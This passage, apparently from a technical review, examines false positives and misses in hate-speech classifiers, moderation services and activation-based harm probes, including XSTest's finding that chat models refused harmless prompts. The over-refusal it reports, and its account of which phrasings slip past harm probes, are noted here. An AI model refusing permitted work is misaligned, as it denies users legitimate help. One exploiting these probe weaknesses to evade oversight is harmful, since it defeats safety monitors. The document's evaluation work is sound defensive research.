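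*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, with 27 tests for most of them. It leaves out tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

*XSTest* (2023), from a team that again included Röttger and Vidgen, applies the method to refusals by chat models. It has 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The team found that several leading models from 2023 refused many of the harmless prompts, and attributed this to lexical overfitting, or oversensitivity to particular words. One version of Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, while another did. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, altered the refusals but not consistently. Researchers have since run activation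 probes on the same prompts.

### Hate and its denunciation get similar scores

*Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) compared three public classifiers for abusive language on two of HateCheck's tests. It used 140 hateful cases, such as "[group] are disgusting", and 140 denunciations that refer to such statements. At most thresholds, all three classifiers flagged the majority of the hateful cases and the majority of the denunciations.

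They summarised the results in a single number. At each threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, they computed accuracy on the 280 cases, then subtracted the area under this accuracy curve from 1. The result has a simpler meaning than its definition suggests. If $p_H$ is the classifier's output for a hateful case and $p_D$ its output for a denunciation, accuracy at threshold $t$ is

$$A(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_H > t) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_D \le t)$$

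Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the two probabilities into averages:

$$1 - \int_0^1 A(t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - (\bar p_H - \bar p_D)\right]$$

The score therefore depends only on the gap between a classifier's average outputs for hate and for its denunciation. The three classifiers' scores of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.50 correspond to gaps of 0.18, 0.20 and 0. The third classifier, trained on a tweet collection called TweetEval, had the same average output for telling people to stop calling a group disgusting as for calling the group disgusting.

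A classifier can rank texts well even when the gap is small. For example, one that always gave hate 0.99 and denunciations of hate 0.97 would have a perfect AUROC but a score of 0.49 on this measure. The TweetEval classifier's plotted outputs overlapped heavily, though, so it probably ranked them poorly.

### Quoting a claim in order to oppose it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Counter-speech, which people post to challenge harmful statements, often mentions what it opposes. For example, someone who writes that it is inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" repeats the false claim to correct it.

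In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on 1,826 pairs, each made up of a hateful or misleading statement and a reply to it. The classifiers labelled each text as harmful or harmless. Experts wrote the replies to hate, and the replies to misinformation came from social-media users and recruited participants. The longest run of text that a reply shared with its statement averaged 3.44 words. The table shows how many of the statements and how many of the replies the classifiers flagged as harmful.

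| Classifier | Task | Harmful statements flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, tuned on ToxiGen | hate speech | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | hate speech | 63.3% | 20.0% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | hate speech | 73.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | hate speech | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4 | hate speech | 80.0% | 8.9% |
| RoBERTa fake news | misinformation | 94.9% | 97.9% |
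| GPT-4 | misinformation | 92.0% | 10.2% |

Two of the specialised classifiers flagged replies slightly more often than the statements they answered, so they could not tell replies from statements on this data. GPT-4 did much better, but the margins of error for hate speech are wide, at about 5 percentage points either way for GPT-4's 8.9%.

In a separate task, the language models had to decide whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misjudged, compared with 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that this confusion leads to moderation errors. This seems likely, but the comparison can't rule out that the errors coincide because subtle replies are harder to classify in both tasks.

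The error rate also depended on which group a reply defended. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies about hatred of Jewish people and 9.1% of those about people of colour, but under 2% of those about women or migrants. Quotation marks seemed to increase the error rate. Among replies to hate, GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of those with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without, but the 28.6% may be only 2 out of 7 texts, so this is weak evidence. The evidence is somewhat stronger for replies to misinformation, where the rates were 25% and 9.8%.

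### Teaching the distinction

Gligorić and colleagues then changed GPT-4's prompt to define use and mention, explain that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, give a few worked examples and ask the model to reason step by step. The share of replies wrongly flagged as hate fell from 8.89% to 1.55%, while the share of hateful statements caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. For misinformation, the false-positive rate fell from 10.2% to 4.2% and the true-positive rate from 92.0% to 89.6%. The examples alone reduced the false-positive rate for hate to 5.0%, and the instruction alone reduced it to 5.4%.

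The prompt seems to have improved the model's ability to separate statements from replies, rather than just making it more reluctant to flag anything. If the model's scores for statements and replies followed normal distributions with equal spread, reaching a 1.55% false-positive rate just by raising the threshold for flagging would have cut the true-positive rate to about 51%, which doesn't fit these numbers well.

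A builder can teach a linear probe the distinction with examples, but can explain it in words only indirectly, by changing the text around the input and thus the activations. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) trained ordinary classifiers on some categories of HateCheck cases and tested them on the others. Accuracy improved on abilities and groups that the training cases had not covered. This suggests that the classifiers learned more than the sentence patterns they were trained on, although the held-out cases came from the same test suite. A builder who trains on a suite this way has to keep whole categories aside for testing.

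### A harm score based only on words

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme example of reliance on words. One of its measures of harm gives a model's answer ten points for each distinct keyword, up to 100. It matches strings of letters instead of whole words, so "harm" also matches "harmless" and "drug" matches "drugstore".

The paper's appendix applies this score to a refusal. The model declines to "address" the request because the information would be "harmful and illegal". The strings "address", "harm" and "illegal" are all on the list, so the refusal scores 30. A dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0.

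This affected their main experiment, in which they trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests in three different ways, then fine-tuned each version on harmful examples to undo the training. Refusals fell from 100% of ten test prompts to between 20% and 50%. Yet the average harm score fell from 24 to 20 in one version and from 27 to 19 in another, and stayed at 26 in the third. The refusals had contained words that the score counts, and those words disappeared with them. Akram and colleagues therefore relied mainly on OpenAI's moderation score to judge content. Their comparison of the three versions is tentative because it used only ten prompts, but the flaw in the keyword score follows from its definition.

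### Which concepts a toxicity classifier responds to

A trained classifier could make a milder version of the same mistake by treating unpleasant words or the names of certain groups as signs of toxicity. Kim and colleagues' concept vectors offer a way to test for this. The analyst measures whether moving a text's vector slightly along a concept's vector $v$ raises the classifier's score. If $f(r)$ is the toxicity score that the classifier computes from the vector $r$, the sensitivity is

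$$S = \nabla f(r) \cdot v$$

The concept's score is the share of texts for which $S$ is positive. It measures whether the classifier's output responds to the concept, whereas a probe's accuracy only shows that the classifier's activations contain information about it.

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, applied the method to a public toxicity classifier trained on about 1.8 million comments. They put adjectives from five levels of sentiment into the sentence "They are ___", averaged the vectors of 50 such sentences to get each concept vector, and tested each concept vector on 1,000 random tweets. Very negative adjectives raised the toxicity score for 87% of the tweets on average and negative ones for 47%, while neutral and positive adjectives never raised it. The classifier had learned to treat negative sentiment as a sign of toxicity, which is reasonable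 as long as other information can override it.

The results changed when they replaced "They" with the name of a group.

| Subject of the sentence | Very negative adjective | Neutral adjective | Very positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| These people | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Immigrants | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Black people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
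| Gay people | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Disabled people | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

Even very positive sentences about gay people and Black people gave a concept direction that raised the toxicity score for more than 90% of tweets. Insults aimed at disabled people affected the score much less than they should have. The classifier had these problems even though its developers had trained it to reduce bias against harmless mentions of groups and it did well on standard bias measures.

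These scores measure how often toxicity rises, but not by how much. A score of 0.93 could come from increases too small to push any text over a threshold. Nejadgholi and colleagues therefore added a second measure in the 2023 study, which averages the size of the positive sensitivities over all the texts. For sentences that describe protected groups with words of disgust or anger, this average was 0.15 for the TweetEval classifier and 0.04 to 0.05 for the other two. TweetEval was also the classifier that gave hate and its denunciation the same average score.

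They suggest using this measure to compare classifiers when no set of test cases is available. Among three classifiers, it reliably identified only the worst. For disgust aimed at groups without protected status, it ranked the classifier trained on Civil Comments as less dependent on emotion words than the one trained on Jigsaw data (0.05 against 0.08), but test sentences gave the opposite order. The concept vectors in the 2023 study may partly capture the sentence pattern or the presence of a group's name, because each comes from a probe trained to separate short template sentences from random tweets, an absence class.

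### Recent language models as moderators

More recent audits suggest that commercial systems still wrongly flag counter-speech. Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2025 and found that they flagged too much counter-speech and reclaimed language but missed implicit hate.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models one criterion at a time instead of asking whether a text was harmful overall. The appearance criterion covers offensive wording but excludes words that are mild, incidental, joking or quoted, unless they are severe or dominate the text. The intention criterion covers the writer's harmful intent and excludes quotation, criticism and neutral reporting.

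Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and true-positive rate, which together bound the false-positive rate. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of unsafe texts flagged and the share of safe texts passed, so if the first share is above the accuracy, the second must be below it. On the appearance criterion, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 63% and a true-positive rate of 94%, so it passed at most 63% of the safe texts and flagged at least 37%. The table shows these bounds for a collection of news-site comments.

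| Model | Appearance: unsafe flagged | Appearance: safe flagged | Intention: unsafe flagged | Intention: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | at least 43% | 25% | at most 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | at least 37% | 33% | at most 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | at least 42% | 62% | at most 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | at least 39% | 52% | at most 25% |

All four models flagged a large share of comments that the appearance criterion exempts. They raised far fewer false flags when asked about the writer's intention, but the two strongest then missed most comments labelled as having harmful intent. The models did considerably better on a moderation dataset from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of unsafe texts when asked about appearance and 90% when asked about intention, with 86% accuracy on both.

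The labels this study treats as correct are approximate. GPT-4.1 rated each text on six features, such as offensive wording and neutrality of stance, and fixed rules turned the ratings into labels. Some apparent false positives could therefore be texts that GPT-4.1 rated too low. Zhang and colleagues report that human checks on a sample largely agreed with the labels, and that the main results held when they varied the rules' cut-offs. The overall pattern is more certain than the size of the error rates.

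### A service that rarely flagged hard harmless text

An October 2026 audit of Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users, had a more favourable result (Tuzhykov, 2026, in *SITO*). The audit used 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages, covering bullying, gambling harm and four kinds of fraud or manipulation.

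Language models wrote all the cases, and most of the harmless ones closely resembled harmful ones. Some were legitimate messages on the same subject, such as a bank's real fraud warning. Others were minimal-edit contrasts, which kept the opening, sender and most of the words of a harmful message but removed every harmful element, such as a request for money or secrecy.

In English, the service flagged 88.6% of harmful cases and 1.3% of harmless ones. In texts originally written in Ukrainian, it flagged 92.6% of harmful cases and 4.3% of harmless ones. The table breaks down the false positives by type across all languages.

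| Harmless text | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Minimal-edit contrasts | 10 of 171 (5.8%) |
| Legitimate messages on the same subject | 8 of 624 (1.3%) |
| Educational or protective texts | 0 of 133 |
| Accounts of past incidents | 0 of 126 |
| Unrelated everyday messages | 0 of 99 |

A test with only unrelated messages as negatives would have found no false positives. The service correctly classified every warning and every account of a past incident, which are this domain's closest equivalent to counter-speech. It also classified both messages correctly in 139 of 149 pairs of a harmful message and its minimal-edit contrast.

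The higher false-positive rate in Ukrainian comes from the minimal-edit contrasts. All seven Ukrainian false positives were among the 36 contrasts in that language, while only 3 of the 111 English contrasts were false positives. None of the 12 contrasts translated from English into Ukrainian was a false positive, so the language is probably not the cause. The Ukrainian contrasts may have kept some of the harmful content, in which case it was correct to flag them. The same problem arose while the audit was being prepared, when a second language model judged 38 of the first 71 contrasts written by Gemini to be still harmful, and Tuzhykov had to regenerate them.

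Results may well be worse in practice. Claude and Gemini wrote nearly all the cases, and on 54 English cases written by a third model, Qwen, the service caught only 19 of 28 harmful messages and flagged 2 of 26 harmless ones. Where harm is rare, even a false-positive rate of around 1% can mean that most flagged messages are harmless. The audit was also not fully independent, because the vendor engaged the company that commissioned it, although Tuzhykov reports that the vendor had no editorial control.

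The service was weakest on reports by bystanders. It flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators and 89.9% of those from victims of ongoing harm, but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. The audit counts these reports as harmful because a moderator should see them, even though the writer only mentions the harm. A detector that has learned to ignore mentions of harm could miss them for the same reason that it correctly passes warnings. Tuzhykov didn't test this explanation, and sent the reports without the special settings that the service offers for them. Builders still have to decide which mentions should raise an alarm before they label any as harmless, because a warning about a scam and a report of one in progress may contain much the same words.

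## Testing harm probes on matched requests

Harm probes on a chat model's activations have the same difficulty distinguishing between users' requests, such as a request for a phishing email and a request for a warning about phishing emails. Schwarz tested whether probes trained in the usual way can tell such requests apart. His procedure is worth copying because it fixes every probe setting before scoring any matched pairs.

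### Training on one contrast and testing on another

The training data come from two public collections: AdvBench, which consists of harmful instructions, and Alpaca, which consists of everyday ones.

1. Run 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests through the model, and compute the mean difference at every layer.
2. Score another 100 requests from each collection, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC.
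3. Set the threshold at the fifth percentile of the 100 new AdvBench scores, so that the probe catches about 95% of them.
4. Check the probe on the remaining 320 AdvBench requests and on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.
5. Apply the same layer, direction and threshold to the matched pairs.

Step 3 uses only harmful requests, so it controls how many of them the probe misses but not how many harmless ones it flags.

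Language models drafted the matched pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. The harmful request in each pair is for something that would materially enable or carry out harm. The other is for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence, and has a similar form. The 450 pairs are divided into four sets that don't overlap. The table shows the results for the main set of 70 pairs.

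| Model | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched requests | Pair ranking | Harmful flagged | Matched harmless flagged | XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.886 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 3 of 250 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 0 of 250 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 1 of 250 |
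| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 0 of 250 |

The true-positive rate on matched requests was 0.943 to 1.000, and the false-positive rate was 0.686 to 0.986. In the other three sets, with 120, 217 and 43 pairs, true-positive rates ranged from 0.837 to 1.000 and false-positive rates from 0.465 to 1.000.

In Llama, all 70 harmful requests scored above the threshold of 8.871, but so did 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The probe therefore classified 71 of the 140 requests correctly, one more than a filter that blocked every request would have. The scores still carry some information, because the harmful request outscored its partner in 58 of the 70 pairs.

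A better threshold would reduce the errors, but many would remain. Schwarz kept each probe's direction, chose a new threshold on four-fifths of the pairs and counted the errors on the remaining fifth, repeating this until he had tested every pair. The Llama probe still misclassified 46 of the 140 requests, or 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two Qwen probes did best, with 32 errors each.

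### How every pair can be in order when no threshold works

Three invented pairs show how this happens.

| Topic | Harmful request | Score | Harmless request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | Write an email that tricks bank customers out of their passwords. | 6 | Write a warning about emails that trick bank customers out of their passwords. | 5 |
| Fake reviews | Write ten fake reviews to ruin a rival café. | 4 | Find the fake reviews among these ten for a café. | 3 |
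| Exam cheating | Help me hide notes from the examiner. | 2 | Help me find hidden notes as an examiner. | 1 |

The harmful request scores higher in all three pairs, so pair ranking is 1. For AUROC, we compare each harmful request with all three harmless ones. The harmful score of 6 is higher than all three harmless scores, the 4 is higher than two of them and the 2 is higher than one, so AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

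The threshold has to be below 2 to catch all three harmful requests, but then the probe also flags the bank warning and the search for fake reviews. A threshold of 5 flags no harmless requests but misses two harmful ones. At 3.5, the probe misses one harmful request and wrongly flags one harmless one. Every possible threshold makes at least two errors on the six requests. If everyday requests score about −5, a builder who has seen only everyday requests might choose a threshold of 0, which flags all six.

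As in the earlier example with two coordinates, topic affects the score more than the requested action does. The effect of topic cancels only when comparing requests within the same pair.

Schwarz checked how much the pairing matters by shuffling the harmless partners within each category of request. In Llama, pair ranking fell from 0.829 to 0.712, close to the AUROC of 0.701. In Qwen 2.5 32B it fell only from 0.929 to 0.880, about as large a drop as chance could produce. Topic differences within a category therefore seem to matter less for the Qwen probe, which also has the highest AUROC.

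### Why the same probes passed XSTest

The probes flagged at most 3 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, although the prompts contain alarming words. In each model, the middle 80% of scores for the matched harmless requests lay entirely above the middle 80% of the XSTest scores.

Schwarz reports this shift but doesn't test its cause. One likely cause is subject matter. Many XSTest prompts use a dangerous word for a harmless subject, such as killing a Python process. The matched requests are about harmful material, which someone wants to classify, analyse or defend against. A probe that responds to subject matter would score the matched requests higher, whether or not they are legitimate.

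Length and form may also contribute. Requests in the main set have 20 to 38 words, while XSTest's are mostly short questions. These probes use each coordinate's largest value over the tokens, and that value can only rise or stay the same as a text gets longer. Testing either explanation would require harmless requests that vary in subject while length and phrasing stay the same.

A classifier can also pass XSTest without using a model's activations. Schwarz trained a simple one on counts of short letter sequences in the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests. It flagged only 2 of the 250 XSTest prompts, but 56 of the 70 matched harmless requests. Another detector, which scored activations while the model was writing its answer, flagged 63 to 70% of the XSTest prompts and 46 to 74% of the matched harmless requests. Good results on XSTest are therefore poor evidence of how a detector will treat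 legitimate work on dangerous subjects, and a builder needs to test on both XSTest and matched requests.

### Other classifiers with the same training data

The mean difference is a crude way to fit a probe, so Schwarz also tried logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. He fitted all three to the same activations and set their thresholds by the same rule. For comparison, he trained two classifiers that use no activations, one on counts of words and two-word phrases and the other on letter sequences. Both give more weight to rare items.

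| Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched | Harmful flagged | Matched harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean differences (5 probes) | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Other activation probes (15) | 0.998–1.000 | 0.726–0.893 | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 | 73% | 66% |
| Letter-sequence counts | 0.987 | 0.567 | 79% | 80% |

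The other activation probes flag few harmless requests but miss at least a third of the harmful ones. On the original data, they caught 92 to 97% of held-out AdvBench requests and flagged none of the 250 XSTest prompts, so a builder who ran only those checks would have thought the probes were nearly perfect.

The threshold probably accounts for part of this failure. The fifth-percentile rule sets it just below most AdvBench scores, and a classifier fitted closely to AdvBench may give lower scores to harmful requests in another style. For logistic regression in Qwen 2.5 32B, choosing a new threshold on matched pairs reduced the errors from 42 to 23 out of 140. In Llama, logistic regression still made 42 errors after the same change, hardly better than the mean difference, so the direction also contributed to the failure.

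On the original data, a classifier can reach 0.976 by counting words, so a probe's AUROC of 0.998 is little evidence that it detects harmful intent. On matched requests, the word-count classifier is close to chance and the activation probes are clearly better. The activations therefore carry some information that transfers to matched requests, but not enough for the probes to work as a filter.

### Training with matched labels

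Schwarz next trained classifiers on the matched pairs themselves, using the last token of the request in three of the models. He kept both requests of a pair in the same split, training or test, so that no classifier could learn a pair's topic in training and use it in testing. AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs, and 0.930 to 0.982 when he applied the classifiers trained on the main set to the sets of 120 and 217 pairs.

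These results show that a probe can separate most of the requests when its training data include the right contrast, but the probe may not be detecting harmful intent. A classifier based on word counts also improved, from 0.535 to 0.955, when its training data included matched pairs. The harmless requests may use words like "classify" or "review" more often, a pattern that could come from the models that drafted them or from the person who accepted them.

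The activation classifiers made between 5 and 16 errors out of 140, compared with 17 for word counts. But when Schwarz combined activation predictions with a text-only classifier, AUROC didn't improve in any of the three models, so it's unclear how much the activations add to the words on this set.

### Reducing the weight of topic by whitening

A probe can also improve without matched labels. Schwarz assembled 4,082 other requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, and used 3,008 of them to fit a whitened mean difference:

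$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, as in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, computed after a step that reduces the number of dimensions.

Suppose the class means differ by 4 for topic and by 1 for the requested action, and the variance within each class is 16 for topic and 0.25 for action. Whitening divides each difference by its variance, so the new weights are 4/16 = 0.25 for topic and 1/0.25 = 4 for action. Topic goes from four times the weight of action to a sixteenth of it. Whitening reduces the weight of topic like this only if each class covers varied topics. If all the harmful requests were about crime and all the harmless ones about cooking, topic would vary little within each class and keep a large weight.

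On the main set, the whitened probes had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 and ranked every pair correctly. Schwarz then used separate requests from his new collection to set a threshold, again at the fifth percentile of the harmful scores. With this threshold, the probes flagged 66 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and 11 to 18 of the 70 harmless ones. On the other three sets, they flagged 81 to 91% of harmful requests and 5 to 14% of harmless ones.

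This is a large improvement, but we can't attribute all of it to whitening. The new probes also had different training data, averaged over the tokens instead of taking the largest values, and used the model's normal chat format. Schwarz also chose the whitened probes for the threshold test because he already knew they ranked the matched pairs well, so new pairs could give worse results.

The false-positive rate remains hard to predict even for these probes. Each probe flagged 1 of the 479 harmless requests (0.2%) used to set the threshold, but the probes flagged 16 to 26% of the harmless requests in the main matched set.

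### How far these results go

Schwarz, who wrote the preprint alone, defined the pairs and labelled them himself. As a check, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled all 900 requests separately, and its labels matched his on 94.2%. Leaving out the pairs where the labels differed changed AUROC by at most 0.023. However, the model rated the two requests in a pair as similar in form in only 72% of its assessments, so the pairs are matched less closely in form than in topic. Schwarz withholds the texts because some are dangerous, so other researchers can't inspect the pairs.

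The pairs are also synthetic, and a version of Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the tested models, drafted the main set. All five models are fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the Llama model and the smaller Qwen model are versions with their refusal behaviour removed. With 70 pairs, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Llama's AUROC runs from 0.648 to 0.761.

Before the test, Schwarz defined what would count as this kind of failure. Among other conditions, AUROC had to fall by more than 0.10, and the error rate had to stay above 20% even after he chose a new threshold, both with 95% confidence. The Llama probe and the two Mistral probes met every condition. The Qwen probes didn't, because their error rates could plausibly have been below 20%. The exact rates would probably change with other pairs, but the drop from the original data appeared in all five models and all four sets.

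### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

In an earlier experiment, reported in *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in requests with something harmless. They told it to keep the grammar and length and to choose replacement words that looked or sounded similar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

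The probes were support vector machines trained on the last token's vector from the last layer. One probe for Gemma-3-4b, trained with AdvBench as the harmful class and Alpaca as the harmless one, was 99.0% accurate on the original data and 24.4% accurate on the cleaned AdvBench requests.

The cleaned requests are harmless, so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe correctly passed 24.4% of them and flagged the other 75.6% as harmful. A caption in the paper wrongly describes accuracy on the cleaned requests as high. Across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned requests.

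A second test supports this reading. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned requests without changing their meaning, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 82.7% for the Gemma probe and from 20.6% to 96.0% for the Llama 3.1 8B probe. The texts were harmless before and after rephrasing, so the probes must have been responding to wording or sentence form.

Some of the cleaned sentences are odd, which could affect the results. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o replace "launder money" with "lauder clothes". A nonsensical request may resemble the harmful class more than a fluent one does, and rephrasing might have removed the nonsense as well as changing the form. Testing hand-written harmless requests in the same form would rule this out.

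Sentence form may also explain why these probes missed so many harmful requests from other collections. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, a collection of harmful questions, and tested them on AdvBench. The Gemma-3-4b probe classified 11.9% of AdvBench requests as harmful, and the Llama 3.1 70B probe classified 0.4% as harmful. AdvBench consists mostly of commands, like much of Alpaca, so probes that had learned to separate questions from commands would classify those harmful commands as harmless.

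Wang and colleagues found false-positive rates of 40 to 80% on XSTest's harmless prompts, while Schwarz found rates of 0 to 1.2% with mean-difference probes. Schwarz also tried logistic regression and a curved boundary and got no false positives, so the type of classifier probably doesn't explain the difference. The two studies used different layers, thresholds and ways of combining tokens, and any of these could matter. Someone building a probe can't assume that a published XSTest result for another probe will apply to theirs, even on a similar model.

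### False alarms from single words in long conversations

Deployed filters often score every token so that they can follow a conversation as it develops. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies such probes for conversations about chemical and biological weapons, and reports that a few high-scoring words could trigger an alarm in harmless text. In one case, the probe flagged a conversation in which a novelist asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was a suitable name for a fictional disease.

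He et al. note that earlier probes were trained on plenty of harmless text from the same fields and still produced these false alarms. They attribute part of the problem to how the probe combines the scores of many tokens into one.

Their starting point is a method that averages the token scores $z$ over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \tfrac{1}{16}\left(z_t + z_{t-1} + \dots + z_{t-15}\right)$$

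During training, the older method weights each window by the exponential of its average score, so one high-scoring window can dominate a long conversation. The new method averages the eight highest window scores. For harmless conversations, it also penalises uneven scores among the windows that look most suspicious. Applying the penalty to harmful conversations as well made detection slightly worse, probably because the harmful parts of a real conversation can be far apart.

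The improvement is large on general tests. On the biology data, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% rose by 35.55%, which appears to mean percentage points. Ordinary AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, because AUROC covers all false-positive rates and most of the gain was at very low ones.

The gain was much smaller on a test designed for keywords. He and colleagues created 448 prompts by combining 64 alarming biological terms with harmless contexts such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. The new method beat the older one by 1.53 AUROC points in Llama and 2.66 in Qwen3, and came second among the detectors tested in both models. All the probes and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on this test than on the general biology data.

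One reason may be that the windows overlap. Suppose a single keyword scores 79 and the tokens around it score −1. Every 16-token window that contains the keyword then averages (79 − 15)/16 = 4. There are 16 such windows, so one word can produce all eight of the highest-scoring windows unless they are required not to overlap.

Harmful and harmless conversations are also harder to tell apart when both are about biology. He et al. measure this with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. With Llama, the new method scored 96.0% when most of the harmless examples were ordinary chats, but 68.3% when both classes were conversations about biology. It still raised false alarms about a game in which players spread a virus, and it had trouble with long technical discussions between professionals.

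### Telling a training fault from a representation fault

Schwarz's counts give a rough idea of where the errors come from. The table shows how many of the 140 requests in the main set each version of the probe got wrong.

| Model | Mean difference, transferred threshold | Same direction, new threshold | Whitened probe with other training data | Logistic regression trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
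| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 46 | 20 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 70 | 46 | 16 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61 | 32 | 15 | 12 |

The second column changes only the threshold, which accounts for 23 of the 69 errors in Llama. The last two columns differ in layer, token, input format and training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the direction. But they show that most of the errors were avoidable with the same language model. The whitened probe is particularly informative because neither its direction nor its threshold depended on matched labels.

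The probes therefore seem to fail on matched requests mainly because of the training contrast. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in subject, wording and sentence form as well as in harmfulness, and nothing in the training data penalises a probe for using all of these differences. The results on cleaned requests also suggest this cause. Wang and colleagues conclude that probing inherently relies on superficial patterns, because logistic regression and a small neural network failed as their support vector machine did. But they trained all three classifiers on the same kind of data, with no cleaned requests among the negatives, so their result can't show what a probe would learn from a better contrast. The matched-label results suggest it would learn a lot more.

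They also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that harmful requests and their cleaned versions overlapped. The representation could still contain the distinction, because such a plot keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most. A probe can use a direction in which they vary little, just as opposites with nearly identical embeddings can still be separable.

There is some evidence that the models themselves can distinguish the requests. Schwarz gave 151 matched pairs to Qwen 2.5 32B and asked which request in each pair would be more harmful to fulfil. The model chose correctly in 97.7% of trials, while the probe ranked 87.4% of the same pairs correctly. The comparison favours the model, because its prompt contained both requests and indicated that one was harmful. The result also doesn't show that the distinction is available at the layer and tokens a probe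 uses.

Keywords in long conversations trigger alarms partly because of the rule that combines token scores. Better negative examples may reduce these alarms, but the evidence from He and colleagues suggests that the rule also has to change. Their fine-tuned classifier had the same trouble with keywords even though training could change its internal features, so the problem is not specific to linear probes.

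None of the three studies shows that the model's representation is at fault. To test for that, a tester would train a probe on matched pairs from many topics, try every layer and several ways of combining tokens, and test on pairs from new topics. If the probe still failed while people could reliably label the requests from their text, the model's activations probably would not contain the distinction, at least not in linear form. If people also needed facts from outside the text, such as whether the user was authorised, neither new training pairs nor another layer would help.

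## Choosing the training examples: opposites, absences and matched pairs

If harm probes fail mainly because of the contrast in their training data, choosing the negative examples is the builder's most important decision. In the two-coordinate example, a probe trained only against unrelated text also flagged condemnations of violence, and one trained only against condemnations flagged half of all unrelated text. In real models, a direction learned from opposites may also carry over poorly to new topics, and matched pairs can contain shortcuts of their own.

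### Opposites need more topics than absences

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call training against the opposite pole bipolar fitting, and training against an absence class unipolar fitting. To compare them, they wrote sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts, with several versions of each sentence. For example, "I found the film wonderfully engaging" has a negative version ("painfully dull"), a neutral version about watching the film in the evening, and a version in which the speaker has no strong feelings about it.

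Coverage measures how well the mean difference computed on some topics matches the mean difference on held-out topics. It is the share of the held-out difference's squared length that lies along the direction fitted on the other topics. It is 100% if the two differences lie on the same line and 0% if they are at right angles. The table gives averages over five language models.

| Concept | Against the opposite pole | Against a neutral description | Against a stated lack |
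|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 28% | 42% | 71% |
| Political stance | 13% | 61% | 59% |
| Depression | 24% | 32% | 67% |

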